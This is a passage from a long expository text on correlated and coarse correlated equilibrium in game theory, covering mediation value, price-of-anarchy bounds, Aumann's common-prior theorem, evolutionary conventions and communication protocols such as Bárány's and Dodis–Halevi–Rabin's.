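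Chicken also has a potential, which equals 1 when exactly one driver yields and 0 otherwise. But this potential has two separate peaks, and no path of small steps connects them, since a driver can only dare or yield.

### Why three randomising players leave room for improvement

Rudov and colleagues asked more broadly which Nash equilibria correlation can improve in a typical game, without fixing in advance what counts as an improvement. Suppose a planner wants to maximise something linear in the probabilities, such as the total payoff or the chance of some event. Unless several correlated equilibria tie for best, the best one is a corner, or *extreme point*, of the polytope. A Nash equilibrium that is not an extreme point can therefore at most tie for best, whichever linear objective the planner chooses.

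They proved that a regular Nash equilibrium is an extreme point of the correlated equilibrium polytope if and only if at most two players randomise. An equilibrium is *regular*, roughly, if it shifts only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that in all but a negligible set of games, every equilibrium is regular.

When every player has two actions, the proof is mostly counting. With n players there are 2n obedience conditions, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so there are at most 2n + 1 equations. If a plan gives positive probability to more than 2n + 1 profiles, there are more unknowns than equations, and some small change to the probabilities, as well as its reverse, keeps every equation true. The plan then lies between two others and cannot be a corner. If all n players randomise independently, all 2ⁿ profiles have positive probability. Two players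 give only 4 profiles and up to 5 equations, so the argument first applies with three players, who give 8 profiles and at most 7 equations.

To illustrate the spare direction, suppose three firms each decide whether to enter a market with room for two. An entrant earns 1 if at most two firms enter and loses 3 if all three do, while staying out pays 0. If each firm enters with probability 1/2, an entrant's expected payoff is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0, the same as staying out, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The table compares it with two plans in which a mediator draws the number of entrants and then picks the firms at random.

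| Number of entrants | Independent | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 45% | 0% |
| One | 37.5% | 0% | 51.9% |
| Two | 37.5% | 45% | 34.6% |
| Three | 12.5% | 10% | 13.5% |

Under Plan A, a firm told to enter has a 3/4 chance of being one of two entrants and a 1/4 chance of being one of three, so its expected payoff is again 0. A firm told to stay out would also expect 0 from entering, since it would have a 3/4 chance of being alone and a 1/4 chance of being the third entrant. The same checks hold for Plan B. The independent equilibrium is a weighted average of the two plans, so a planner worried about overcrowding would prefer Plan A to it, and one worried about an empty market would prefer Plan B.

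Counting is not enough when players randomise over different numbers of actions. Suppose one player uses four actions and two others use two each. That makes 16 profiles against 17 equations, so the counting argument proves nothing. Rudov and colleagues rule out such cases with what they call the *polygon inequality*. If player i randomises over kᵢ actions, then in a regular equilibrium

kᵢ − 1 ≤ Σ (kⱼ − 1),

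where the sum runs over the other players. A player who uses kᵢ actions must be indifferent among them, which imposes kᵢ − 1 equations on the others' probabilities. The others have only Σ (kⱼ − 1) probabilities to adjust. For the player with four actions, this would require 3 ≤ 1 + 1. The inequality also implies that a regular equilibrium never has exactly one randomising player, and that if there are exactly two, they use equally many actions.

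The theorem implies that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, then either nobody randomises in it, as in the Cournot duopoly above, or exactly two players do, as in matching pennies.

### From arbitrary objectives to payoffs

A planner may improve some objective without making any player better off. In the entry game, Plans A and B leave every firm's expected payoff at 0, because staying out gives a payoff of 0 whatever the others do. This is a coincidence that small changes to the payoffs would remove. Suppose each firm also receives 1 whenever both of its rivals stay out, whether or not it enters. No firm's incentives change, but the firms' expected total payoff is now 0.75 if they choose independently and 1.35 under Plan A.

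Rudov and colleagues proved that in a generic game, whenever three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has a strictly higher total payoff. But that correlated equilibrium may itself be a Nash equilibrium. In the original entry game, it is an equilibrium for two particular firms to enter and the third to stay out, which gives a total of 2. The theorem therefore shows that heavily randomised equilibria are poor choices, but it does not show that a mediator can improve on every Nash equilibrium.

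Making *every* player better off requires more players to be randomising. In a generic game with n players, 8 + log₂ n randomisers are enough, so a game with 1,024 players needs at most 18. The number grows logarithmically because a planner needs about n independent directions in which to adjust the equilibrium to raise n payoffs at once, and each additional randomiser doubles the paper's lower bound on the number of such directions.

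Chicken's mixed equilibrium has only two randomisers, so it is a corner of the polytope, but both drivers prefer the mediator's plan, which gives them 8/3 each instead of 2. This is possible because a corner only has to be the best choice for *some* objective. The mixed equilibrium is best for a planner who wants the drivers to do the same thing as often as possible and counts crashes and mutual yielding as equally good. In a correlated equilibrium, neither of those outcomes can be more likely than either outcome in which only one driver yields. Their combined probability is therefore at most 1/2, and only the mixed equilibrium reaches that bound. A planner who cared about the drivers would not have this objective. On a graph of the payoffs, (2, 2) lies strictly inside the region that correlated equilibria can reach.

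### How large the gain can be

For games with no negative payoffs, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, measured the gain from correlation by the *mediation value*, the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total in any Nash equilibrium. In the running example, the mediation value is (16/3)/5, or about 1.07.

The running example belongs to a family of games in which a lone darer gets x, the driver who yields to them gets 1, and each gets x − 1 if both yield. The best Nash total is x + 1, and the mediator's plan with three equally likely outcomes gives a total of 4x/3. As x grows, the ratio of the mediator's total to the Nash total approaches 4/3. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that no game with two players and two actions each can exceed this ratio. A mediator can recommend the cooperative outcome more often if the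 temptation to deviate is weaker, but then players who randomise independently also reach it more often. In Aumann's version of Chicken, for example, a mediator can get both drivers to yield together half the time, but the mixed equilibrium is also better, and the ratio is 9/8.

Correlation can improve on Nash equilibrium without limit once one player has a third action or there is a third player. Ashlagi and colleagues give a three-player game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every player a payoff of zero. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 3 chooses west or east.

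| | Left, west | Right, west | Left, east | Right, east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

Players 2 and 3 now share a coin that player 1 cannot see. On heads they play right and west, and on tails they play left and east. Player 1 tosses a separate coin to choose up or down. Player 1 expects a payoff of 3 from either row. On tails, player 2 expects 2 from left and 1.5 from right, and the other instructions leave players 2 and 3 indifferent. The three players average 3, 1 and 1/4, so all of them gain. If player 1 could see the shared coin, player 1 would always choose down on tails and player 2 would then switch to right, so this would no longer be an equilibrium.

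In a simple *congestion game*, each player picks a facility, such as a road, and gets a payoff that depends on how many others pick it. How much a mediator can add depends on how payoffs fall as a facility fills up. With two facilities and linearly falling payoffs, the mediation value is at most about 1.62 for any number of players, though the highest value Ashlagi and colleagues found in an example is 9/8. If payoffs can fall in any pattern, the value is unbounded even with three players.

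These ratios depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken doesn't change the players' incentives, but it lowers the mediation value from 1.07 to 1.01.

Ashlagi and colleagues also defined the *enforcement value*, the highest total in the payoff table divided by the highest total in any correlated equilibrium. It measures how much is lost because the mediator can recommend actions but cannot enforce them. In Chicken it is 6 ÷ (16/3) = 9/8. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma it is 3, since a lone defection yields a total of 6 and the best correlated equilibrium yields 2.

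### How much harm a mediator can do

A mediator can also make things worse, as in the plan for Chicken with no mutual yielding, which has a lower total than any Nash equilibrium. In some games there is a limit to this damage. The *price of anarchy* compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, reviews the bound for *valid utility games*, which Adrian Vetta introduced in 2002 to study problems such as where competing shops should locate. These games have a measure of social value V, such as the total custom the shops serve, with three properties:

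- Another participant never lowers V, and adds less to it the more participants there already are.
- The players' payoffs add up to no more than V.
- Each player gets at least the amount that their presence adds to V.

Vetta proved that every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value V*. Tim Roughgarden later extended the bound to correlated equilibria, so even a malicious mediator cannot push the value below V*/2.

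Suppose the mediator's plan gives an average value of V, and the best outcome has value V*. Each player could ignore the mediator and play their part of the best outcome, earning at least the value that part adds to the other players' recommended actions. Because of diminishing returns, these added values sum to at least V* − V on average. Nobody gains by ignoring the mediator, so the players' average payoffs under the plan must also sum to at least V* − V. But those payoffs sum to at most V, so V is at least V*/2.

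The bound is tight even without a mediator. Suppose ten sellers each choose between a main square with sales worth 1 and nine side streets with sales worth 0.1 each, and sellers in the same place share its sales equally. If all ten choose the square, each gets 0.1 and nobody gains by leaving. Their total is 1, but it would be 1.9 if they spread out with one seller in each place. With n sellers and n − 1 side streets worth 1/n each, the ratio of these totals is n/(2n − 1), which approaches 1/2 as n grows.

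Fujii studies games in which the players also have private information. If their information is independent and the mediator must rely on their reports, the guarantee is still one half. It is weaker if the mediator already knows everyone's information or can verify the reports, because the mediator can then do more harm. Fujii gives an example in which the value falls to 0.441 of the optimum, and proves that it cannot fall below about 0.316. If the players' information is correlated, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of players n grows.

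### Committing before the draw

Moulin and Vial responded to the failures of correlated equilibrium by asking more of the players. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE), each player decides whether to accept the mediator's plan before hearing any recommendation. Those who accept must do as the plan says, and those who decline choose a fixed action, knowing only the plan's probabilities. A plan p is a CCE if, for every player i and every action bᵢ,

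Σ p(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ p(a) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all action profiles a. A player with m actions has m of these conditions instead of m(m − 1). Adding up a player's obedience conditions over all the recommendations gives the CCE conditions, so every correlated equilibrium is also a CCE.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) and a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends the same action to both players. A player who follows the plan always ties and gets 0. A player who instead commits to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation also gets 0 on average, since the opponent is equally likely to play each of the three actions. The plan is therefore a CCE. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent will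 also play rock, and would switch to paper.

Forges and Ray present a game from Moulin and Vial in which commitment helps both players.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Row always does better with top than with bottom. Once bottom is eliminated, Column always does better with left, and then Row does better with top. A correlated equilibrium never recommends an action that this process eliminates, so the only correlated equilibrium is (top, left), which gives each player 3.

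Now suppose the plan picks one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. Each player averages (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. If Row declines, Column is equally likely to play left, centre or right, so Row expects 8/3 from top, 8/3 from middle and 1 from bottom. Column also expects at most 8/3 from declining, so both players accept. Without the commitment, Row would deviate on hearing "bottom", knowing that Column was about to play right and that top would give 4 instead of 2. If a fair coin instead chooses between (middle, centre) and (bottom, right), each player averages 4.5, compared with 3.5 from the best fixed action.

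Commitment adds nothing in games where every player has only two actions. If such a player wants to play b when told to play a, they would do at least as well by declining the plan and always playing b. CCE and correlated equilibrium are therefore the same in these games, so the best plan for Chicken doesn't change.

### Duopolies, public goods and contests

Economists have used coarse correlated equilibrium mainly in games where correlated equilibrium offers nothing beyond Nash equilibrium. Forges and Ray report that Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014) studied a class of such games, which are symmetric, have two players, and include duopolies and the provision of public goods. Coarse correlated equilibria bring substantial improvements in these games.

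A duopoly with economies of scale shows how this can happen. Suppose the price is 25 minus total output, and each firm can produce up to 10 units, with q units costing 10q − q²/4. In the Nash equilibrium each firm produces 6 and earns 27. The game has a strictly concave potential, so no mediator can improve on this by recommendations alone. Suppose instead that the firms agree to toss a coin to decide which of them produces 10 units while the other shuts down. The winner earns 75, so each firm expects 37.5. A firm that declines faces a rival that produces 5 on average, and can earn at most 33.3, so both firms accept. But the loser of the toss will want to back out, because producing 3⅓ units against the winner's 10 would earn it about 8.3 instead of nothing.

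In the earlier duopoly, where production was free, even commitment does not help. Each firm could decline and produce 4 while the other follows the plan. The two firms' gains from doing so add up to (Q − 8)², where Q is the plan's total output. If Q differed from 8 with positive probability, at least one firm would expect to gain by declining. Every CCE therefore keeps total output at 8 and joint profit at 32, as in the Nash equilibrium.

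Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg turned this type of calculation into a general test. A profile a* in which nobody randomises is the only CCE of a finite game exactly when there are positive weights γᵢ such that

Σ γᵢ [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ)] < 0

for every other profile a. In words, whenever play departs from a*, the players would gain on (weighted) average by going back to their own part of it. If a unique CCE does involve randomising, then exactly two players randomise, over two actions each, in a game like matching pennies.

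They applied the test to contests, in which two players spend effort to win shares of a prize. In the best-known version, the prize is worth 1, each player's share is their fraction of the total effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. Each player spends 1/4 in equilibrium. Both would be better off agreeing to spend less, since they would still split the prize in half, but no CCE achieves this. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg proved that the same holds in any two-player contest that always awards the whole prize, provided that it has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises and each has a unique best response. Such contests are strategically equivalent to zero-sum games. The players' shares always add up to the whole prize, so adding the rival's cost of effort to each player's payoff, in suitable units, makes the two payoffs sum to a constant without changing either player's incentives.

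### What makes the commitment credible

The CCE conditions ensure that players want to accept the plan, but they do not stop a player from reneging after hearing bad news. Something outside the game has to prevent that. The most direct solution is for players to hand over the decision before the draw, so that they cannot reconsider afterwards. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg interpret CCE as delegation of this kind, to an intermediary that acts on the players' behalf, such as a platform, a cartel or an AI agent.

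Such an arrangement can benefit the players but harm others. The coin toss in the duopoly raises the price from 13 to 15, so the firms gain at the buyers' expense. Competition authorities try to prevent this kind of agreement, and the firms could hardly ask a court to enforce it. Partly for this reason, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg are interested in games with a unique CCE, where a regulator can predict the outcome without knowing what intermediaries the players use.

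The definition also assumes that the other players keep following the plan when somebody declines it. Players in Moulin and Vial's game would accept the plan even without this assumption. If one player's refusal led both to return to the Nash equilibrium, the refuser would get 3 instead of 8/3, which is still less than 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the assumption rules out cooperation. As long as the other player's behaviour stays the same, a player does better by declining and always defecting than by accepting any plan that has them cooperate, so mutual defection is the only CCE. An intermediary that could make the other player defect in response to a refusal could sustain mutual cooperation.

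## Doing without the mediator: shared beliefs, conventions and conversation

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road rarely have a mediator with them. Their actions can still be linked if each has some idea of what the other will do, if both follow a local custom, or if they talked beforehand. (Learning from past play can link them too.)

### Aumann's theorem

In his 1987 paper, Aumann replaced the mediator with the players' own beliefs. He took the Bayesian view that people can assign a probability to anything they are unsure about, including what another player is about to do. He assumed that each player maximises their expected payoff given what they know, and that this is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He also assumed a *common prior*, a single probability distribution from which all the players start, so that they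 disagree only when they have different information. He proved that under these assumptions the players' actions follow a correlated equilibrium.

The model looks like a correlation device, but a state now describes everything any player might be uncertain about, including the action each player takes. Each player knows their own action.

The proof starts with the cells of player i's partition in which i chooses aᵢ. Because i is maximising, aᵢ is a best response in each of them. Merging these cells, weighted by their prior probabilities, gives the obedience conditions for aᵢ, as in the earlier argument for replacing a more elaborate device with a mediator. The common prior supplies the weights. If the players had different priors, each player's conditions would hold for a different distribution, and there might be no single distribution that satisfied them all.

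Aumann called the theorem "embarrassingly easy to prove". The proof of the converse is just as short, since any correlated equilibrium becomes a model of this kind if we take the mediator's possible draws as the states.

In Chicken, suppose both drivers at first think the three outcomes without a crash are equally likely, and each then learns only their own intention. If Row intends to yield, Row thinks there is an even chance that Column will dare, just as if a mediator had told Row to yield. Each driver chooses without randomizing, and the probabilities describe the other driver's uncertainty about that choice.

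Correlation of this kind does not require collusion. In one of Aumann's examples, player 3 chooses among three payoff tables while players 1 and 2 choose a row and a column. With the middle table, all three get 2 if the other two choose (top, left) or (bottom, right), and nothing otherwise. Each outer table gives player 3 a payoff of 3 at just one of those two combinations. If the two combinations seem equally likely, player 3 will stay with the middle table, because an outer table then has an expected payoff of only 1.5. No Nash equilibrium gives anyone more than 1. Aumann suggested that players 1 and 2 might act alike because they went to the same business school, while player 3 does not know what the school teaches.

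Nash equilibrium requires the players to know more about each other. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) summarises a 1995 result of Aumann and Adam Brandenburger that if two players know each other's beliefs and know that they are both rational, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. With more players, the beliefs must also be common knowledge and come from a common prior. In the plan for Chicken, a Row driver who yields does not know whether Column is certain that Row will yield or gives it a probability of one half.

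### Probabilities for one's own actions

Including a player's own choice in the description of the world is odd, because it seems to leave the player no choice. Aumann replied that the model takes the point of view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will do. The players remain free to do as they like.

Players also seem to treat their own actions as evidence. Column dares a third of the time overall but half the time when Row yields, so yielding seems to make Column more likely to dare. Aumann's answer was that Row is reacting to the information that led Row to yield, not to the act of yielding. Frahm (2015) objects to combining a common prior with free choice in this way, arguing that a common prior rules out independent choices of strategy.

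*Epistemic Game Theory* (Dekel and Siniscalchi, 2015) uses an example from Brandenburger and Dekel to show what goes wrong when players are given beliefs only about each other to try to avoid the problem.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 7, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Middle** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 7 | 0, 5 | 7, 0 |

Suppose (top, centre), (middle, left), (middle, right) and (bottom, centre) each happen a quarter of the time. Before either of the first two outcomes, Row thinks left and centre are equally likely, so top and middle both have an expected payoff of 3.5. Before either of the other two, Row thinks centre and right are equally likely, so middle and bottom both have an expected payoff of 3.5. Column is also indifferent between the actions it uses. Both players are rational given their beliefs, and those beliefs come from a common prior.

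But this is not a correlated equilibrium. Whenever Row plays top, Column plays centre, so Row would get 2 instead of 0 by switching to the middle row. Row breaks ties in a way that matches Column's behaviour, and Row's beliefs do not take this into account. Aumann's conclusion therefore depends on how he treats players' own actions. To recover it, Dekel and Siniscalchi add the condition that once we know a player's beliefs, the player's choice gives no further information about the others.

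### Where would a common prior come from?

Aumann pointed out that nearly all of the economics of information assumes a common prior. He also thought economists were right to treat probabilities differently from tastes, because it makes sense to ask an expert for a probability but not for what your tastes should be. He argued that people can reasonably disagree when they have different information, but have no rational basis for disagreeing if they have always had exactly the same information.

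Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that a common prior is unjustified on one reading of the model and makes no sense on the other. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, sets out the dispute in detail. If the prior is what the players really believed at some earlier time, nothing in Bayesian theory requires their beliefs to have matched, and the players must also have held probabilities about their own future choices, which Gul found problematic. On the other reading, there was no earlier time, and the model only records the players' current beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs and so on. The prior is then notation for generating those beliefs, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the players to share it.

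Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, since theories often rely on situations that never happened. He proved that players have a common prior if people with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin answers that this premise already contains the conclusion, and that sports betting, where bookmakers depend on disagreement, suggests people do disagree on the same information.

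In finite models, the common prior assumption holds exactly when there is no bet among the players that every player expects to win whatever they have learned. Dov Samet gave a short proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (1998). The drivers who each trust a different horse fail this test, since both would expect to win a bet on their favourites. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) also responds to objections like Gul's by restating the assumption in terms of players' actual beliefs.

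These results clarify what a common prior means, but they don't explain why strangers would have one. Herbert Gintis, whom Hédoin quotes, calls common priors "the product of common culture". That is plausible, but it means that correlated equilibrium follows from rationality plus a shared culture, not from rationality alone.

### Rationality without a common prior

Without a common prior, common knowledge of rationality has much weaker implications. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that it leads to *correlated rationalisability*. In a finite game, the actions this allows are those that remain after we repeatedly delete any action that is worse than some other action, or some mix of actions, whatever the others do. In Chicken we can delete nothing, so common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out even a crash, which happens if each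 driver is sure that the other will yield.

Brandenburger and Dekel also proved that correlated rationalisability is equivalent to a refined form of *subjective correlated equilibrium*, in which players may disagree about the probabilities of the device's signals. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain that, instead of having a wrong belief about how Column behaves, Row can have a right belief about how Column reacts to each signal and a wrong belief about which signal Column will get. Forges and Ray note that the refinement requires players to respond optimally even to signals they thought impossible.

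Aumann used a zero-sum game to show how little subjective correlated equilibrium rules out. The table gives the amount that Column pays Row.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (top, left), where Row wins 1. Suppose a device recommends only the four cells at the lower right. Row thinks the two cells worth 9 to Row have a total probability of 2/3, and Column thinks the same of the two cells worth 9 to Column. Although the game is zero-sum, each player expects to win 3 by obeying, which is more than the 2 available from top or left.

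Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos proved that such disagreements and mistakes in processing information can explain the same decisions by players. An economist can therefore keep the common prior and assume instead that people misread their signals.

In *Two Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium* (2020), Christian Bach and Andrés Perea showed that rationality and a common prior, the conditions in Aumann's theorem, characterise his original definition, which allows general signals. The simpler definition, in which each player hears only a recommended action, also requires "one theory per choice", meaning that a player who takes the same action on two occasions must hold the same belief about the others both times. The earlier example in which a public coin selects one of two equilibria violates this condition, because Row can dare in either equilibrium but with different beliefs about Column.

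### Deriving the concept from axioms

Brandl takes a different approach and asks which plans a sensible theory could accept. A *solution concept* assigns a set of acceptable plans to every game, where a plan is a probability distribution over action profiles. Brandl proved that correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies six axioms:

- *Totality:* every game has at least one acceptable plan.
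- *Continuity:* if the payoffs of a sequence of games approach those of a final game, and acceptable plans for them approach some plan, then that plan is acceptable in the final game.
- *Convexity:* any weighted average of two acceptable plans is acceptable.
- *Consistency:* a plan that is acceptable in two games with the same actions is also acceptable when chance decides which of them the players face. Brandl represents this situation by averaging the payoffs.
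- *Consequentialism:* if we add an exact copy of an action, the mediator may divide the old recommendation between the two copies in any fixed proportion. That proportion cannot depend on what the other players hear.
- *Rationality:* a plan never recommends an action that is worse than some other single action whatever the other players do.

Together, these axioms imply that players maximise expected payoffs using what they learn from their recommendations, even though none of the axioms refers to beliefs or expected payoffs after a recommendation. In the last step of the proof, Brandl considers a plan that breaks an obedience condition in some game and constructs a second game in which the plan is a correlated equilibrium. Brandl chooses the second game so that, in the average of the two games, some recommended action is worse than an alternative in every case. If we accepted the plan in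 the first game, consistency would require us to accept it in the average game, which would violate rationality.

Coarse correlated equilibrium results from changing two of the axioms. *Strong consequentialism* lets the mediator divide a recommendation between copies in any way, even one that reveals what the others have heard. Correlated equilibrium fails this requirement. In the earlier game with interchangeable actions a and b, a player who heard b could infer that the other player had heard c, and so disobeyed. The information makes no difference to players who commit before hearing anything. *Weak rationality* only requires that if one action is better than all the player's others in every case, the plan sometimes recommends it. Moulin and Vial's plan satisfies this axiom even though it sometimes recommends bottom to Row, which is always worse than top.

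If an axiom is dropped, other solution concepts can satisfy the rest. Nash equilibrium satisfies all six axioms except convexity. Choosing the plans with the highest total payoff violates rationality, as Aumann's prisoner's dilemma shows. It is not yet known whether continuity is necessary. The axioms don't settle the argument over common priors, because a plan is defined as a single distribution for all the players.

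### Conventions

A traffic light directly gives drivers a shared distribution. Each driver can see the light or infer what it shows the other, and both know what the colours mean. The meanings are arbitrary, since red could just as well mean "go", but no driver gains by reversing them alone. Hédoin describes Gintis's view that social norms work the same way, as a "choreographer" that issues instructions to everybody.

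Drivers can also use something already there, such as who reached the narrow stretch first. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed how animals could settle a contest, such as a fight over territory, by a difference between them, even one that does not affect the payoffs. Under the "bourgeois" rule, the owner of a territory fights ("plays hawk") and the intruder retreats ("plays dove").

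A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of mutants with any other strategy would do worse than the rest of the population. Suppose animals play the Chicken game from the running example, where daring is the hawk strategy and yielding is the dove strategy, and each animal is equally likely to be the owner or the intruder. The table gives a mutant's payoffs in a population that follows the bourgeois rule.

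| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner dares, intruder yields | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always dare | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always yield | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Owner yields, intruder dares | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The bourgeois rule does strictly best against itself, so it is stable. It can also invade a population that ignores ownership and dares half the time. Any strategy earns 2 against that population, but bourgeois animals earn 2.5 when they meet each other. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that when opponents always have different roles, no evolutionarily stable strategy randomises. For example, a mutant that always dares as an owner never meets another owner, so daring as an owner does not become less attractive as the mutant spreads.

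The bourgeois rule, under which owners dare and intruders yield, might arise from a small initial bias. If owners happen to dare slightly more than half the time, intruders do better by yielding. As more intruders yield, owners do even better by daring, and the population moves towards the bourgeois rule. But if owners start out slightly more timid than that, the same process can lead to the opposite rule, which is just as stable in this model. Maynard Smith thought that a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, might be an example. When a spider driven from its hiding place runs into another's, the occupant leaves to look for a new one. The opposite rule is probably rare because an intruder who wins becomes an owner and must then give way to the next intruder. The simple model leaves out this change of roles.

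Field evidence for a pure convention is harder to find than the theory suggests. Nicholas Davies (1978) studied speckled wood butterflies, whose males defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and found that the resident always won. When he removed a resident and let another male settle, the newcomer beat the returning owner. When two males seemed to regard themselves as the resident, their fight lasted about ten times as long as usual. But Alastair Stutt and Pat Willmer (1998) argued that residents win because sunlight has warmed them up, which would link ownership to fighting ability and make the contest asymmetric.

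If both sides recognise ownership with certainty, it is a public signal and can only select among Nash equilibria. Conventions can do better when the players perceive their roles imperfectly. Suppose that in thick fog each driver can tell only whether they reached the narrow stretch well ahead of the other. Row and Column are each well ahead 35% of the time, and the rest are near ties. The rule "go only if you were well ahead" produces the earlier plan in which obeying is strictly better, so the rule is also evolutionarily stable. Each driver averages 2.65, more than the 2.5 from an ordinary first-come rule. Better visibility would hurt both drivers, since a driver who could recognise a tie would go. Martin Cripps (1991) studied this link between stability and strict obedience more generally in *Correlated Equilibria and Evolutionary Stability*.

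Correlation can also come from who meets whom. If a third of Row drivers always dare and meet only drivers who yield, while the rest always yield and meet daring and yielding drivers equally often, each pair of actions occurs as often as under the mediator's three-way plan. George Mailath, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked developed this idea in *Correlated Equilibria and Local Interactions* (1997).

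### What two people can achieve by talking

Conventions take time to develop, but players who can talk could try to build a device on the spot. They can easily make a public coin by having Row and Column each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, with Row getting to dare if the words match. If both choose at random, the words match half the time, and neither driver can change that by choosing differently.

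Private, linked signals are much harder for two people to produce. Suppose the drivers' private information is independent at the start. Each message depends only on what its sender knows privately and what both have heard so far. Given the whole conversation, Row's private information is therefore still independent of Column's. The drivers then choose their actions independently, and in equilibrium those actions must form a Nash equilibrium, so a conversation of any length achieves no more than a public coin.

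Other people can help. Imre Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities by talking. A simplified protocol for Chicken, with two honest helpers, shows how private conversations can link the drivers' instructions:

1. The first helper puts the three outcomes without a crash in a random order, say (yield, dare), (yield, yield), (dare, yield). The helper privately gives Row the list "yield, yield, dare" and Column the list "dare, yield, yield".
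2. The second helper, who hasn't seen the lists, picks a position from one to three at random and privately tells it to both drivers.
3. Each driver follows the instruction at that position on their own list.

If the position is two, both drivers yield. Row knows only that the position doesn't contain Row's "dare", which leaves two equally likely outcomes, as with the mediator. The first helper doesn't know the position and the second doesn't know the order, so neither knows what the drivers will do.

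A dishonest helper could ruin this by sending lists that don't match. Bárány's full result covers players who lie when they gain from it. It relies on private channels, on being able to check earlier messages in a dispute, and on the threat that the others will hold a cheat to the *punishment level*, the lowest payoff they can force on a player who best responds. It assumes no limit on anyone's computing power. The number of players matters because when two players disagree about a private message between them, the others have to work out which one lied.

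Bárány's conversation is only a Nash equilibrium, so it can rely on threats that players would not want to carry out, because punishing a cheat may hurt them too. Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Communication without Mediation* (1998) requires a *sequential equilibrium*, in which players would still want to follow their strategies after somebody has cheated. The players punish a cheat by moving to a Nash equilibrium that is worse for the cheat than the planned correlated equilibrium, so the method works only if the game has such an equilibrium. Two players also need more than talk, such as urns or sealed envelopes that they can inspect later. Chicken meets the condition on punishment, since the equilibrium in which the other driver always wins gives a cheat only 1.

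### Encryption in place of a mediator

In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin removed the need for helpers or envelopes by assuming that players have limited computing power. In their protocol, two players draw a pair from a known list, and each learns only their own half. For Chicken, each half is a move, with "dare" written as 1 and "yield" as 0.

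1. Row shuffles the three pairs, encrypts every number so that only Row can decrypt it, and sends the list to Column.
2. Column picks one pair at random without being able to read it. Column disguises the encryption of Row's number, so that Row won't recognise which pair it came from. Column also tosses a coin to decide whether to flip the hidden number meant for Column. The encryption scheme allows both changes without decryption. Column sends the pair back.
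3. Row decrypts the pair. The first number is Row's instruction. The second tells Row nothing, because Column may have flipped it. Row sends it to Column.
4. Column undoes any flip and reads Column's own instruction.

The draw is fair as long as either Row shuffles at random or Column picks at random. To prevent cheating at the other steps, the players attach *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that they followed the rules without revealing anything else. Without these proofs, Row could fill the list with three copies of (dare, yield).

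Row learns the result first and might want to stop after reading "yield". If Row stops, Column holds Row to the punishment level by daring, which leaves Row with at most 1. Row expects 2 from carrying on, so it does not stop. This works in every two-player game because a player who obeys a recommendation in a correlated equilibrium is best responding to what the other might do, and so always expects at least the punishment level.

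Dodis and colleagues proved that the players can obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game in this way, provided that neither can break the encryption and neither cares about the tiny gain from trying to guess the key. The limit on two-person talk still holds for players with unlimited computing power, because a player who could decrypt the list would know both instructions, and the conversation would again be a public signal. As in Bárány's protocol, the threat of punishment may not be credible. It is credible in Chicken, because Column wants to dare if Row is going to yield.

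These protocols replace a mediator who only gives instructions. A mediator who also collects private information is harder to replace, because the players then need a reason to report it truthfully.

### Ruling out the wrong equilibrium

All of these protocols make the intended plan an equilibrium, but not the only one. The players can also ignore what was said and play one of the lopsided equilibria, just as they can ignore a mediator. A designer might therefore want *full implementation*, a set of rules under which every equilibrium leads to the intended outcome.

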